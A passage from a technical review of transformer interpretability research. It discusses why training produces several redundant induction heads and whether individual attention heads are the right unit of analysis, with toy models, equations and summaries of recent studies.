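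Partly specialised heads can still substitute for each other because nearly all of them respond to an exact repeat of ordinary text. Such a repeat contains both the long match that 5.1 needs and the short one that 5.5 needs, and it also works for a head that matches by sound or meaning. These heads then attend to the same place or to the same word, and their contributions add up. Removing one may do little harm because the others already supply enough of the answer.

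These heads may not be able to replace each other equally well. Head 5.5 still attends to the right token on long matches if 5.1 is missing, but 5.1 attends little to the right token on the one-token matches that 5.5 handles. If the attention scores are a good guide, removing 5.5 should do more damage on one-token matches than on longer ones, while removing 5.1 should do little damage on either. An experiment that averages over long repeats would miss the cases where removing 5.5 does the most damage.

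Having both heads could also be useful in itself. A single matching token is weak evidence about what comes next, and on such a match mainly head 5.5 promotes the predicted token. On a longer match both heads promote it, so support for the prediction rises more sharply with better evidence than it would with two identical heads.

But specialisation between groups does not explain the number of heads within each group. Feucht and colleagues removed dozens of token heads, and their results do not show that each one had its own speciality. A network trained by Singh and colleagues is stronger evidence that the need to handle different kinds of match cannot be the only reason models form several induction heads. All its sequences pose the same kind of problem, with matches of the same length, and all eight of its second-layer heads still learned some induction, though they may favour different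 labels.

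## Why does training build more induction heads than the task needs?

Surplus induction heads probably form mainly because training adjusts every head at once to reduce the same prediction error, and nothing in the procedure limits induction to one head. Extra heads also speed up learning. Most of the evidence comes from small networks and simplified mathematical models, which do not explain why a large language model ends up with a particular number of induction heads.

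### One head can do the job

*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang, E and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLP layers can perform basic induction to any desired accuracy. The construction is the standard two-head circuit. Its previous-token head attends purely by position, and a penalty that grows with distance keeps almost all of its attention on the preceding token. For text of any length, the error is at most $C/e^{p}$, where $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the steepness of the distance penalty.

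They also proved a version for matches of several tokens. The extra heads this version needs are in the first layer, as in the circuit D'Angelo and colleagues describe. Neither theorem gives a reason to have several induction heads in the second layer. Both theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

Singh and colleagues retrained a two-layer network from its original random starting weights eight times, each time keeping only one of the eight second-layer heads switched on throughout training. Every head learned the task on its own, with nearly the same accuracy as the full network. But the sudden drop in loss came later than it did with all eight heads, so they concluded that the extra heads help the network learn faster.

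Training Head 3, the strongest head, with each of the other seven in turn produced loss curves close to the full network's, which suggests that the second head supplies most of the gain in training speed. The network was trained without dropout, so redundancy does not depend on it.

### Heads in a race

Head 3, the first to emerge in the full network, also learns fastest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may be competing to reduce the loss. In this account, the fastest head removes much of the error, which leaves the others less to learn from.

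They checked this across five sets of starting weights by measuring how many training sequences each head, trained alone, needed to bring the loss below about 0.28. A network that splits its prediction evenly between the two labels in the sequence has a loss of 0.69. Heads that learned faster alone tended to be stronger in the full network, but a head's accuracy in a keep-one ablation predicted its strength better than its learning speed did.

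A simple race between heads does not explain Head 1, which is the third slowest of the eight heads when trained alone, yet the second to emerge in the full network and the second strongest. The paired runs did not explain this, because the pairs learned in a different order from the one in which heads emerge in the full network. The researchers suggest that Head 3's presence may help Head 1 learn sooner.

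The starting weights also affect how well the two layers fit together. In another experiment, the researchers gave a new network the finished first layer of a trained one. The second layer learned much faster if both networks had started from the same random weights. A first layer from a different starting point performed the same function, but its output lay in directions that the new second layer's starting weights picked up less well.

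### Three parts that depend on each other

An induction head is useful only if several things work at once, and this affects the race between heads. Singh and colleagues studied these dependencies by *clamping*, or fixing part of the computation at its ideal form throughout training while the network learned the rest. They focused on the circuit that includes Head 3.

When they supplied a perfect induction attention pattern, so that the network only had to learn to copy, the loss fell smoothly from the start. When they supplied the copying instead, the loss still had a short plateau and a sudden drop. Supplying both the copying and the first layer's previous-token step made the loss curve much smoother. They concluded that three parts have to develop together: the previous-token step, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label.

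They compare this to learning three vectors whose product must match a target. Near zero, each vector has little effect because the other two are so small. A step of size $\varepsilon$ in all three vectors reduces the loss by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^3$, whereas with two vectors the reduction is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. With more parts, learning therefore takes longer to start, then speeds up as the parts improve together.

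### A worked example of the race

A simple model shows how the number of parts can affect whether one head takes over or several share the work. It is an illustration, not a published result. Two heads make contributions $c_1$ and $c_2$ to an output that should equal 1, and training reduces the squared error

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - c_1 - c_2)^2 .$$

Write $r = 1 - c_1 - c_2$ for the error that remains. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, a factor $x$ in head $h$'s contribution changes at the rate

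$$\frac{dx}{dt} = r\,\frac{\partial c_h}{\partial x} .$$

Every factor starts at 0.10 in the stronger head and 0.08 in the weaker head. The factors within a head start equal and follow the same rule, so they stay equal, and a single number $u_h$ can describe each head.

If a contribution has only one factor, then $c_h = u_h$ and $du_h/dt = r$. Both heads gain the same amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.02. They end at 0.51 and 0.49.

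With two factors, $c_h = u_h^2$ and $du_h/dt = r\,u_h$. Both heads now grow by the same percentage, so the ratio $u_1/u_2$ stays at 1.25. The ratio of their contributions is $1.25^2 \approx 1.56$. Since the contributions must add up to 1, they end at about 0.61 and 0.39.

With three factors, $c_h = u_h^3$ and $du_h/dt = r\,u_h^2$, so the head that is ahead grows by a larger percentage. Dividing by $u_h^2$ shows that $1/u_h$ falls at the same rate $r$ in both heads, so the difference between the two values stays constant:

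$$\frac{1}{u_2} - \frac{1}{u_1} = 12.5 - 10 = 2.5 .$$

Training stops when $u_1^3 + u_2^3 = 1$. Solving the two equations together gives $u_1 \approx 0.992$ and $u_2 \approx 0.285$, so the contributions $u_1^3$ and $u_2^3$ are about 0.98 and 0.02.

Now suppose both heads use the same previous-token head, so one of the three factors is a shared number $s$. Then $c_h = s\,u_h^2$ and $du_h/dt = r\,s\,u_h$. The shared factor speeds up both heads equally, so their ratio stays at 1.25 and the contributions again end at 0.61 and 0.39. This holds for any positive starting value of $s$.

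| Parts of each head's contribution | Shares at the start | Shares at the end |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 56% and 44% | 51% and 49% |
| Two factors | 61% and 39% | 61% and 39% |
| Three separate factors | 66% and 34% | 98% and 2% |
| Three factors, one of them shared | 61% and 39% | 61% and 39% |

With three separate factors, a head that starts slightly stronger ends with nearly all of the total. Smaller starting values strengthen this effect. If the factors start at 0.010 in one head and 0.008 in the other, the weaker head ends with less than 0.01% of the total. Sharing one factor removes the stronger head's advantage. In the network that Singh and colleagues trained, several induction heads share previous-token heads, which may partly explain why more than one became strong.

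Sharing could also explain how Head 3 might help Head 1. In the model, the stronger head improves the shared factor, which helps the weaker head. If $s$ also starts at 0.10, the weaker head reaches a contribution of 0.1 in about 7.1 units of time alongside the stronger head, compared with 9.5 alone. With three separate factors, the stronger head can only slow the weaker one, because it reduces the error that both learn from.

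The model also learns faster with more heads. In the two-factor case, the total contribution $S$ follows $dS/dt = 2S(1-S)$, so it reaches one half at time

$$t = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-S_0}{S_0},$$

where $S_0$ is the total at the start. One head with factors of 0.10 takes 2.30 units of time, and eight such heads take 1.22. The extra heads speed up learning simply because they give the network a higher starting point.

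Nothing in the model removes a surplus head once it has formed. When the heads' contributions add up to 1, the error is zero and the factors stop changing, however the contributions are split. Weight decay, a common addition to training that pulls weights towards zero, does not always favour a single head. In the two-factor case, the sum of the squared factors is $2(c_1 + c_2)$, which is the same for all these splits. With three separate factors, weight decay does favour a single head.

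The model simplifies real transformers in several ways. Real attention weights cannot exceed 1, so a head that attends perfectly can improve only by copying better. A real head may copy some tokens better than others, whereas the heads in the model differ only in strength. Language models also train on a different loss. It never quite reaches zero, so training continues to strengthen heads after the language model's answers are correct.

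The choice of optimiser may matter even more. Singh and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight and so reduces the advantage of weights with large gradients. At the extreme, if every factor grew at the same speed, the three-factor shares would be 52% and 48% instead of 98% and 2%. The percentages in the table are therefore not predictions for a real network.

### Do later heads learn what earlier ones get wrong?

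In the worked example, the weaker head learns the same thing as the stronger one, but less of it. Singh and colleagues also considered a "residual heads" hypothesis, in which later heads form to reduce the errors that earlier heads leave. Their evidence was mixed, and they did not reach a conclusion.

On its own, Head 3 gets 1,553 training sequences wrong. If the other heads had specialised in Head 3's mistakes, they should have done better on these sequences than on the full set. Instead, they tended to do worse. Head 5, for example, was right on 56.41% of them, compared with 64.65% of all sequences. This counts against the hypothesis and suggests that these sequences are harder in general.

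The copying errors fit the hypothesis better. The researchers gave each head a perfect attention pattern, so any remaining mistakes had to come from copying. Head 3 was relatively poor at copying two of the five labels, while Heads 1 and 5, which emerged later, almost never got those two wrong. The later heads may therefore have learned to make up for Head 3's errors on those labels.

But this evidence covers very few mistakes. With perfect attention, Head 3 fails on only 58 of the 78,400 sequences, so nearly all of its original errors came from attending to the wrong place. Only Head 1 did better than usual on those 58. Among the other heads, Head 7's accuracy was 44.83% on them, compared with 70.70% overall. The researchers called this comparison inconclusive.

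The order in which the heads emerged counts against the hypothesis. If each later head learned what Head 3 left over, the heads that learned fastest when paired with Head 3 should also have emerged soonest in the full network, but they did not. The researchers point out that interactions among three or more heads could explain the mismatch.

The tests of individual mistakes also used the finished network, although the hypothesis is about what happens during training. By the end of training, Head 3 has changed in the presence of the other heads. A more direct test would be to take the network just after Head 3 emerges, record which sequences it still gets wrong, and check whether the next head improves predictions on those first.

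### Sharing one pattern before dividing several

Recent theory suggests that heads often begin by learning the same thing and specialize only if there is something else to learn. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained small one-layer transformers on sequences in which the next token depends on the previous twelve. The four most recent matter most, the four before them matter less, and the earliest four matter least. The useful positions are always at the same distances, so this task is not induction.

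After 60 training steps, all three heads in the model attended mainly to the four most recent tokens. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group while the other two remained on the first. By step 1,000, each head had its own group.

Yüksel and colleagues proved for a simplified version of the task that $h$ heads with identical starting weights all converge on the most important pattern, under mild conditions on those weights. Each head then supplies $1/h$ of the required output. Heads that start almost identical stay close together for a while, and this is guaranteed to last longer when the initial difference is smaller. In an experiment where all the heads started with exactly equal attention weights, the model learned the first pattern and then stopped improving.

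When one head leaves the shared pattern, the others make up for its lost contribution. With three heads, each of the remaining two goes from supplying a third of the output to supplying half. They also temporarily learn to cancel errors that the departing head causes while it still attends partly to the old positions. This compensation changes the heads' weights during training, whereas the self-repair described earlier happens within a single run of a finished model, with the weights fixed.

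The theory assumes as many patterns as heads. If there were fewer patterns, we would expect the surplus heads to keep sharing the first one, because they would have no other pattern to move to. This fits the network Singh and colleagues trained, where induction is the only skill the second layer needs and all eight heads learn some of it.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* found a similar progression in a model where attention has to pick out one informative token from random noise. All the heads first align with the part of the signal that stays the same across sequences. They separate later, along directions that vary, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the embedding dimension. Small random differences at the start lead the heads to separate, so which head learns what can vary from run to run.

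Surplus heads do some harm in that model. Softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to attend to still adds noise to the output. Learned output weights can reduce the noise, but they cannot switch a head off for some inputs and on for others. Induction heads in language models can partly avoid this problem by attending to the start token when they find no match, so surplus heads may do less harm there.

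### How much data it takes to divide the work

The amount of training data also limits how far heads specialise. In *Attention Head Specialization*, Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) trained small versions of BERT on datasets of different sizes. Heads that track grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object, emerged sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes.

They then analysed a mathematical model of the kind used in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*. With more data, its heads learn more features of the signal, in order from strongest to weakest. The calculation relies on an assumption from statistical physics that is unproven for this type of problem, but its results matched their simulations.

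When this model is trained with little data and little regularisation, its heads can fit different chance details of the training examples, so they differ without having learned different features. The same could be true of two induction heads with different attention patterns. To show that such heads are specialised, researchers would need to find a difference that persists on new text and helps prediction.

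In a related result, Yüksel and colleagues found that their transformers went through fewer stages when trained on smaller datasets. With only 600 training sequences, the model mostly ignored the third group of tokens. In both studies, too little data left heads without some of the patterns they could have specialised in. Neither study examined induction heads, so we do not know whether more data would make a language model's induction heads more distinct.

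### An extra head in a chain

Training can also produce surplus heads in successive layers. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied a task that chains several induction steps. For example, given "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", the model has to trace "c" back through "b" and "a" to find 3.

Muşat trained three transformers on abstract versions of a three-step problem, each with 12 layers and one head per layer. Each solved it with four working heads, although three would have been enough. In one, a single head could have done the work of the heads in layers 7 and 11. Apart from the first working head, which linked the two tokens in each pair, the three circuits were very different.

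Each layer has only one head, and the four heads work as parts of a longer circuit, so the spare ones are not parallel copies. The other eight heads in each model did nothing useful, so unused capacity does not always turn into duplicates, at least when the heads are in different layers.

Longer circuits may arise because training extends circuits that already exist. Muşat trained a larger, 24-layer transformer on a four-step problem and tracked how its heads developed. An induction circuit emerged first, and later heads extended it one step at a time, reusing what was already there. Training that builds on an existing circuit may not find the shortest one, which may explain the fourth head in the smaller models. The models learned only when the training targets included the intermediate steps, so this gradual construction may depend on such targets.

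### Changing the training data shifts the work between heads

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* estimates how much each training example strengthens a particular head in language models trained on ordinary text. When the researchers retrained small Pythia models, removing the most influential examples delayed the formation of induction heads, and repeating them sped it up.

The same examples tended to strengthen several induction heads at once. In the 14-million-parameter model, the 100,000 examples that most influenced one induction head affected the other induction heads roughly ten times as much as they affected most heads of other types. Many of these examples contained repetitive text such as XML or LaTeX. If induction heads learn from largely the same examples, that would help explain why training strengthens several of them instead of just one.

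In the larger models, however, heads did not always change together. In the 14-million-parameter model, changing the training data altered the induction scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others became stronger. One head's score fell by 0.26, and that head stopped behaving like an induction head. The researchers suggest that larger models can shift a job among redundant heads, though they call these observations preliminary.

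This pattern could arise if two heads are nearly equal in strength early in training. A small change in the data could then change which one becomes stronger, and that head would leave less error for the other to reduce. But the induction scores measure only attention, so they do not show whether the stronger heads made up for what the weakened one used to contribute. Even an unimportant change to the data might change which heads are strongest in a 160-million-parameter model. Retraining the model several times, with different random examples removed each time, would show how much of this variation is due to chance.

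## Is a single head the right unit when several share a mechanism?

A single head is often the wrong unit for studying what a model copies, because heads in a layer that attend to the same places act as one larger head. It is a better unit for studying where the model attends, since each head forms its own attention pattern. But several heads can form their patterns through the same mechanism, and most heads in GPT-2 small seem to have more than one job.

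### Heads with the same pattern add up to one head

For two heads in the same layer with OV matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the same attention pattern $A$ on every text, the combined output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_1 + W_2)\,x_j .$$

The model therefore behaves the same however the two heads divide the work. Imagine a residual stream with two dimensions and two heads that can each copy one dimension. Together they would copy a whole vector if one head copied its horizontal part and the other its vertical part, or if they split it along the two diagonals or any other pair of perpendicular directions. Someone who studied only one head would describe these models differently, although they all compute the same thing.

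Full-size heads have the same freedom. Write each OV matrix as $W_h = O_h V_h$, its writing matrix times its reading matrix. If each head handles 64 numbers, then for any invertible 128 × 128 matrix $G$,

$$W_1 + W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} O_1 & O_2 \end{pmatrix} G \; G^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} V_1 \\ V_2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Splitting each of the two new factors into halves gives two heads of the original size with the same sum. Infinitely many choices of $G$ work, and weight decay does not single one out, because rotating the factors leaves the sum of their squared weights unchanged.

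Real heads rarely have identical patterns. If the two patterns are $A + D$ and $A - D$, where $A$ is their average, the combined output is

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_1 + W_2)\,x_j + \sum_j D_{ij}\,(W_1 - W_2)\,x_j .$$

How the heads divide the work affects the intact model only where their attention patterns differ. The patterns of heads 5.1 and 5.5 in GPT-2 small differ mainly on one-token matches.

The effect of knocking out a head depends on how the computation is divided among heads, even when the intact model's output does not. In the two-dimensional example, removing the first head removes the horizontal part of the vector in one model and a diagonal part in the other. The identity also holds only within a layer, because heads in different layers read different versions of the residual stream.

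### How much can one head copy?

A head in GPT-2 small can read only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. If two vectors differ only in the other 704, the head copies the same thing from both. Two heads with the same attention pattern can together carry up to 128 dimensions, and carrying all 768 would take all 12 heads in a layer.

An induction head may have to copy any of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens. Sixty-four numbers can give every token its own code, but the codes cannot all be very different. Because the unembedding is linear, raising one token's logit also raises the logits of tokens with similar codes.

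If 50,000 tokens had random vectors, a token's closest neighbour would typically have a cosine similarity to it of about 0.50 in 64 dimensions (one head), 0.36 in 128 (two heads working as one) and 0.15 in 768 (a layer using its full width). If one head added 6 to the right token's logit, it would also add about 3.0 to the neighbour's. For the same 6, two heads would add about 2.2 to the neighbour's and the full layer 0.9. Real token vectors are not random, so these figures only illustrate why a wider head can copy more precisely.

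Induction heads with similar attention patterns can add capacity rather than duplicate each other. If each head copies part of the information that identifies a token, removing one would make the copy less precise, but the model might still rank the right token first. A small effect from removing one head therefore does not show that the heads are duplicates. A copying score computed for one head could also understate what the group copies.

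Capacity cannot explain every case. The network that Singh and colleagues trained has only five labels to copy, and its strongest head could perform nearly the whole task alone.

*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) gives some evidence that induction heads duplicate each other in how they match tokens. Predictions got little worse when the researchers shuffled the QK matrices among a model's induction heads, or the OV matrices among its previous-token heads. They traced this to a small subspace that both kinds of head use. Removing that subspace from the attention calculation and keeping only that subspace had large, opposite effects on accuracy. If induction heads divide up the information, they may do so mainly in what they copy after finding a match.

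### More operations than heads

Under the attention superposition hypothesis, several heads would share one job, and each head would also take part in several jobs. The idea comes from work on MLP layers, which can represent more features than they have neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works when few features are active at once. Researchers call the corresponding operations in attention layers *attentional features*, and each would look roughly like a head with a single job.

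Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a small model that fits five attention operations into two heads. The researchers gave each operation a fixed OV matrix and generated random attention patterns for it. The target was the combined output of all five operations, with negative values set to zero. The model received the five patterns and learned a single matrix that mixed both the patterns and the OV matrices down to two each.

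Writing out this procedure shows how the operations interfere. Let $A^k$ and $W^k$ be the pattern and OV matrix of operation $k$, and let $m_k$ be the pair of numbers that says how much of it goes into each head. Before the final step, the two heads together produce

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{l} (m_k \cdot m_l) \sum_j A^k_{ij}\,W^l x_j .$$

The model needs only the terms with $k = l$. In the others, the heads use one operation's attention pattern to move another operation's information. These terms would vanish if the five vectors $m_k$ were all perpendicular to each other, but at most two vectors in a plane can be. The interference does little harm if the unwanted terms are usually small or zero.

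When the researchers plotted the five vectors, they found an arrangement much like those in earlier work on features in superposition. This arrangement depended on the OV matrices being sparse, with mostly zero entries. With dense matrices, they usually saw no sign of superposition. A head that can copy any token has to move a lot of information, so this result may apply less to literal induction than to narrower operations.

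The toy model also leaves out how heads form their attention patterns. It takes the patterns as inputs and can mix them freely, whereas a real head has to compute its own through a softmax.

*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* studies a two-head model that forms its own attention patterns. The task depends on several earlier tokens, and the model solves it perfectly. A head can attend to one token when that token is present and to another when it is absent, so what the head copies also depends on tokens it does not attend to. The two heads use this dependence to compute the answer jointly.

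### Tests on an 18-layer model

In *Progress on Attention* (2025), Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report tests for attention superposition in an 18-layer transformer. They describe the work as preliminary, comparable to results shared at a lab meeting.

Their main tool was the *multi-token transcoder*, a model that learns to reproduce an attention layer's output using many simple features. An encoder first measures how strongly each feature is present at every position. Each feature then moves to later positions along its own attention pattern, a weighted mixture of the real heads' patterns. Finally, a decoder turns the features that arrive into an output vector. If $a_f(x_j)$ is the strength of feature $f$ at position $j$, $\ell_{f,h}$ is its weight on head $h$, and $d_f$ is the direction it writes, the output is approximately

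$$y_i \approx \sum_f d_f \sum_{j \le i} \Big(\sum_h \ell_{f,h}\,A^h_{ij}\Big)\, a_f(x_j) .$$

Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real layer with few active features. The researchers gave theirs 100,000 features, then trained a restricted version in which each feature could use only one head's pattern. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Its features also looked worse and more often linked seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition.

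The better features must combine patterns that differ, because if two heads had identical patterns, a feature could use either one and do just as well. Superposition is one possible reason that combining them helps. Another is that heads like 5.1 and 5.5 move similar information under somewhat different conditions, so a feature tied to one of them would miss some of the movement, even if neither head did anything else.

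The transcoder's induction features relied mainly on heads already known to perform induction. Several of these features had nearly identical weights on the heads, so they moved different information along the same combined attention pattern. We would expect this if the real heads acted as one wide induction head. Each feature can write in only one direction, so copying many tokens takes many features.

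Jermyn and colleagues also grouped features with similar head weights to look for a typical width of induction operation. Narrow operations should have formed small groups and general copying large ones, but the group sizes varied smoothly. Some induction operations may therefore copy most of a token's information while others copy only a small part.

The researchers also tested layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. They trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' value vectors, the numbers each head reads from a position before moving them. One autoencoder covered both layers, and two others covered one layer each. To reach the same error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the other two combined. The researchers took this as significant evidence that attention features span layers.

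This result is stronger evidence that the two layers read similar information than that they perform a single operation. The residual stream carries information forward, so information present at a position in layer 4 may still be there in layer 10. Heads in both layers could read it but move it to different positions. Checking this would require the heads' attention patterns, which value vectors do not contain.

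A year later, Luger and colleagues at Anthropic suspected that some attentional features span several heads, but said that nobody had yet confirmed an example in a real language model. They wanted to see a behaviour that is hard to understand from any one head but clear when several are viewed together.

### Replacing a layer with thousands of narrow heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, take a related approach but let the replacement heads learn their own attention patterns. In Pythia-160M, they replace the 12 heads of each layer with about 6,000 narrow ones, each of which can write in only one direction. Only the 64 most active contribute at any position. The researchers call the narrow heads *attention units* when they treat them as the layer's basic operations.

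One unit performs induction only for the word "you". It matches words that often come before "you", such as "thank" or "with", and copies "you" if "you" followed the same word earlier. The unit draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which both perform induction. In a separate test of each head's overall contribution to induction, head 5.0 scored 4.00 and head 5.7 scored 0.62. A head with a low overall score may therefore matter as much as the strongest head for a particular token.

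To see how common such sharing is, He and colleagues expressed each unit's output in terms of the original heads' outputs and counted how many heads were needed to account for more than 90% of that output.

| Original heads needed | Share of units in Pythia-160M |
|---|---|
| One | About one half |
| Two | About one quarter |
| Three | About one eighth |
| More than three | About one eighth |

By this count, about half of the units draw on more than one head. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers give a figure of about 25%, which matches the table only if they exclude units shared by exactly two heads.

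In their results for Llama-3.1-8B, several units each carry part of a token's identity. For the prompt "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. Induction heads could divide up a token's identity in a similar way, although the units in this example come from the replacement layer and are not the model's own heads.

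The narrow heads are not fully independent. In Pythia-160M, each group of 64 shares one set of QK weights, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers made the QK circuits narrower than those of the original heads. They suggest that some operations may need wide QK circuits. An induction head, for example, has to recognise many different preceding tokens.

### Splitting the weights into components

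In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split up a model's own weights instead of training a replacement layer. The model has four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters. Their method expresses each weight matrix as a sum of pieces that each read from one direction and write to one direction. A piece can span several heads because the method splits the query weights of all six heads, for example, as a single matrix.

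The method looks for pieces of which only a few are necessary for any given token. Weakening or removing any combination of the others should leave the output about the same, and during training the method actively searches for combinations that change it. If two pieces are redundant, the model can lose either one but not both, so this requirement forces the method to count at least one as necessary.

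A head's attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. Leaving aside the effect of distance, query piece $c$ and key piece $c'$ contribute

$$(v_c \cdot x_i)\,(u_c^h \cdot w_{c'}^h)\,(z_{c'} \cdot x_j)$$

to the score in head $h$. The first factor measures how strongly the current position activates the query piece, and the last does the same for the earlier position and the key piece. Only the middle factor depends on the head. It compares the parts of the two pieces that belong to that head, so one pair can raise attention to the same position in several heads.

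The clearest example is in the second of the model's four layers, where head 1 puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token and most of the other heads also attend to it to some extent. The researchers found one query piece, number 316, and one key piece, number 329, that are necessary on nearly every token. Both have their largest weights in head 1 but substantial weights in other heads too. In several heads, the pair raises attention most at short distances and barely changes it or even lowers it at longer ones.

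To test whether the pair causes this attention, the researchers removed query pieces one at a time. Only removing piece 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. They also subtracted just the pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual texts, and attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong. These results are good evidence that several heads get their previous-token pattern from one shared mechanism.

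The heads seem to use this shared pattern to carry different information. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the subspaces that the heads' OV circuits read from, giving more weight to directions in which the data vary. These subspaces overlapped about as much as those of random matrices or slightly less, while the subspaces the heads write to overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more. They suggest that using several heads lets the layer move more information than one head could, but they call the evidence weak.

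This need not conflict with the earlier result that shuffling the OV matrices of previous-token heads does little harm. The two studies used different models, and the shuffling test covers only the information that later heads use for the copying task. Two heads could both carry that information and still differ in everything else they read.

Query piece 316 also pairs with a key piece that responds mainly to punctuation and line breaks. This second pair directs attention to the boundaries between parts of a text, again in most of the layer's heads. Head 1 therefore takes part in two shared behaviours, as the attention superposition hypothesis predicts. But we could identify its previous-token behaviour by looking at head 1 alone, so this behaviour is not the kind of example Luger and colleagues ask for.

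Other pieces belong mainly to one head. Query piece 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and helps detect phrases like "there is". Most of its weight is in head 3, with some in head 5 and almost none elsewhere. The method can therefore find behaviour concentrated in one or two heads, even though most of its pieces have weight in all six.

Weight in several heads is weak evidence that those heads share a computation, as the researchers point out. This is partly because, in the formula, a query piece and a key piece can both have large parts in a head but add nothing to that head's attention score if those parts are perpendicular. The previous-token example is convincing because of the removal experiments.

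### When the right computation is known

Nobody knows in advance which operations an attention layer in a language model should perform, so a head that researchers cannot interpret could be doing several jobs, part of one, or something they have not thought of. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (ICML 2026) avoids this problem by training transformers on artificial sequences for which researchers can work out the necessary computation exactly.

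Several independent hidden processes generate each sequence, and the model has to keep a separate prediction for each. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that transformers trained on such data represent the processes in perpendicular subspaces of their internal vectors. The processes need not have separate heads, even though they have separate subspaces.

The task determines only the heads' combined contribution. Some heads specialise in one process, some work together on one, and others contribute to several. The arrangement depends on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training.

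This can happen even when two heads have different patterns. Suppose that, for one process, the layer has to add 0.5 times the information from the preceding token and 0.3 times the information from the token before it. Two specialised heads could each attend to one of these tokens, with one multiplying its token's information by 0.5 and the other by 0.3. But the heads could also divide their attention as follows.

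| | Attention to the preceding token | Attention to the token before it | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Head 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Total after multiplying | 0.5 | 0.3 | |

Neither head's pattern now shows the rule the layer follows. The same two patterns can also produce the 0.2 and 0.4 that a second process needs, if the multipliers in that process's subspace are −0.1 and 0.7. Head 1 then supports the first process and slightly counteracts head 2 in the second.

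The study recovers the overall rule with a measure called *effective subspace attention*, which combines the heads' attention patterns with what their OV circuits move into a given subspace. The measure can reveal a precise computation when the individual attention maps look meaningless. But in a language model, researchers would first have to find the right subspaces.

### What individual heads can still explain

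Dividing an attention layer into heads is not arbitrary, because each head has its own softmax and is therefore the smallest part of the model that produces a complete attention pattern. Trading OV matrices between heads leaves the output unchanged only when the heads have the same attention pattern.

Chris Olah, who worked on the 2021 paper that introduced induction heads, argued in an online discussion that induction is the main job of most of these heads, though some superposition may be present. He took this as a strong sign that induction is one of the underlying operations researchers are looking for. He and colleagues also describe induction as an operation that usually belongs mostly to a single head, although their "you" unit is an exception.

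Luger and colleagues could explain the rhyming head in Claude Haiku 3.5 without treating it as part of a group. They also studied a head that helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option. On ordinary text, this head does related work in very different settings, such as classifying a text's sentiment or following a dialogue between two speakers. In each example they examined, it found and copied content that the model had marked as relevant.

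Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job across these settings, though they checked only a few examples and are not fully convinced. The settings involve features that barely overlap, which could suggest several separate jobs. But features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream become similar once the head's key weights act on them, so the head apparently treats different kinds of relevant content alike.

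### Heads with several jobs

Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 small's heads do at least two different things. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten autoencoder features in which the head had the largest share. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads.

The autoencoder's features suggested that another head, 10.2, copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicts the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. To check this without the autoencoder, the researchers wrote test texts for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. Removing 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks.

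The 90% figure is much less certain than this one result. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that the inspection could have missed a general rule connecting a head's features. The multiple-choice head in Haiku 3.5 might fail the same test, because its features look unrelated and their connection is visible only in the head's own weights. Ten similar features also do not prove that a head has only one job.

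A second example from Haiku 3.5 is easier to interpret. Earlier work had identified a head that helps the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also links the parts of words and years that the model splits into several tokens, attending from "ability" back to "interpret" in "interpretability" and from "776" back to "1" in 1776. These three behaviours cover most of the examples the researchers saw, and the head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for them.

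Even in this clear case, the description was incomplete. When the researchers tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. They had not noticed this limit in the attention patterns or in their analysis of individual examples.

A head with several jobs is called *polysemantic*, but it doesn't have to be in superposition. An MLP neuron writes in only one direction, so if it responds to unrelated things, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. An attention head can write the results of different jobs in different directions, so later components can distinguish them without information from any other head. *Beyond Components* uses this structure to split single heads into perpendicular directions, and reports independent computations within one head.

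Luger and colleagues do not know whether their head that does three jobs is in superposition. If it is not, the head contains three smaller units, and studying it together with other heads would not help separate them. The right unit can therefore be smaller than a head as well as larger.

### Errors in the alternatives

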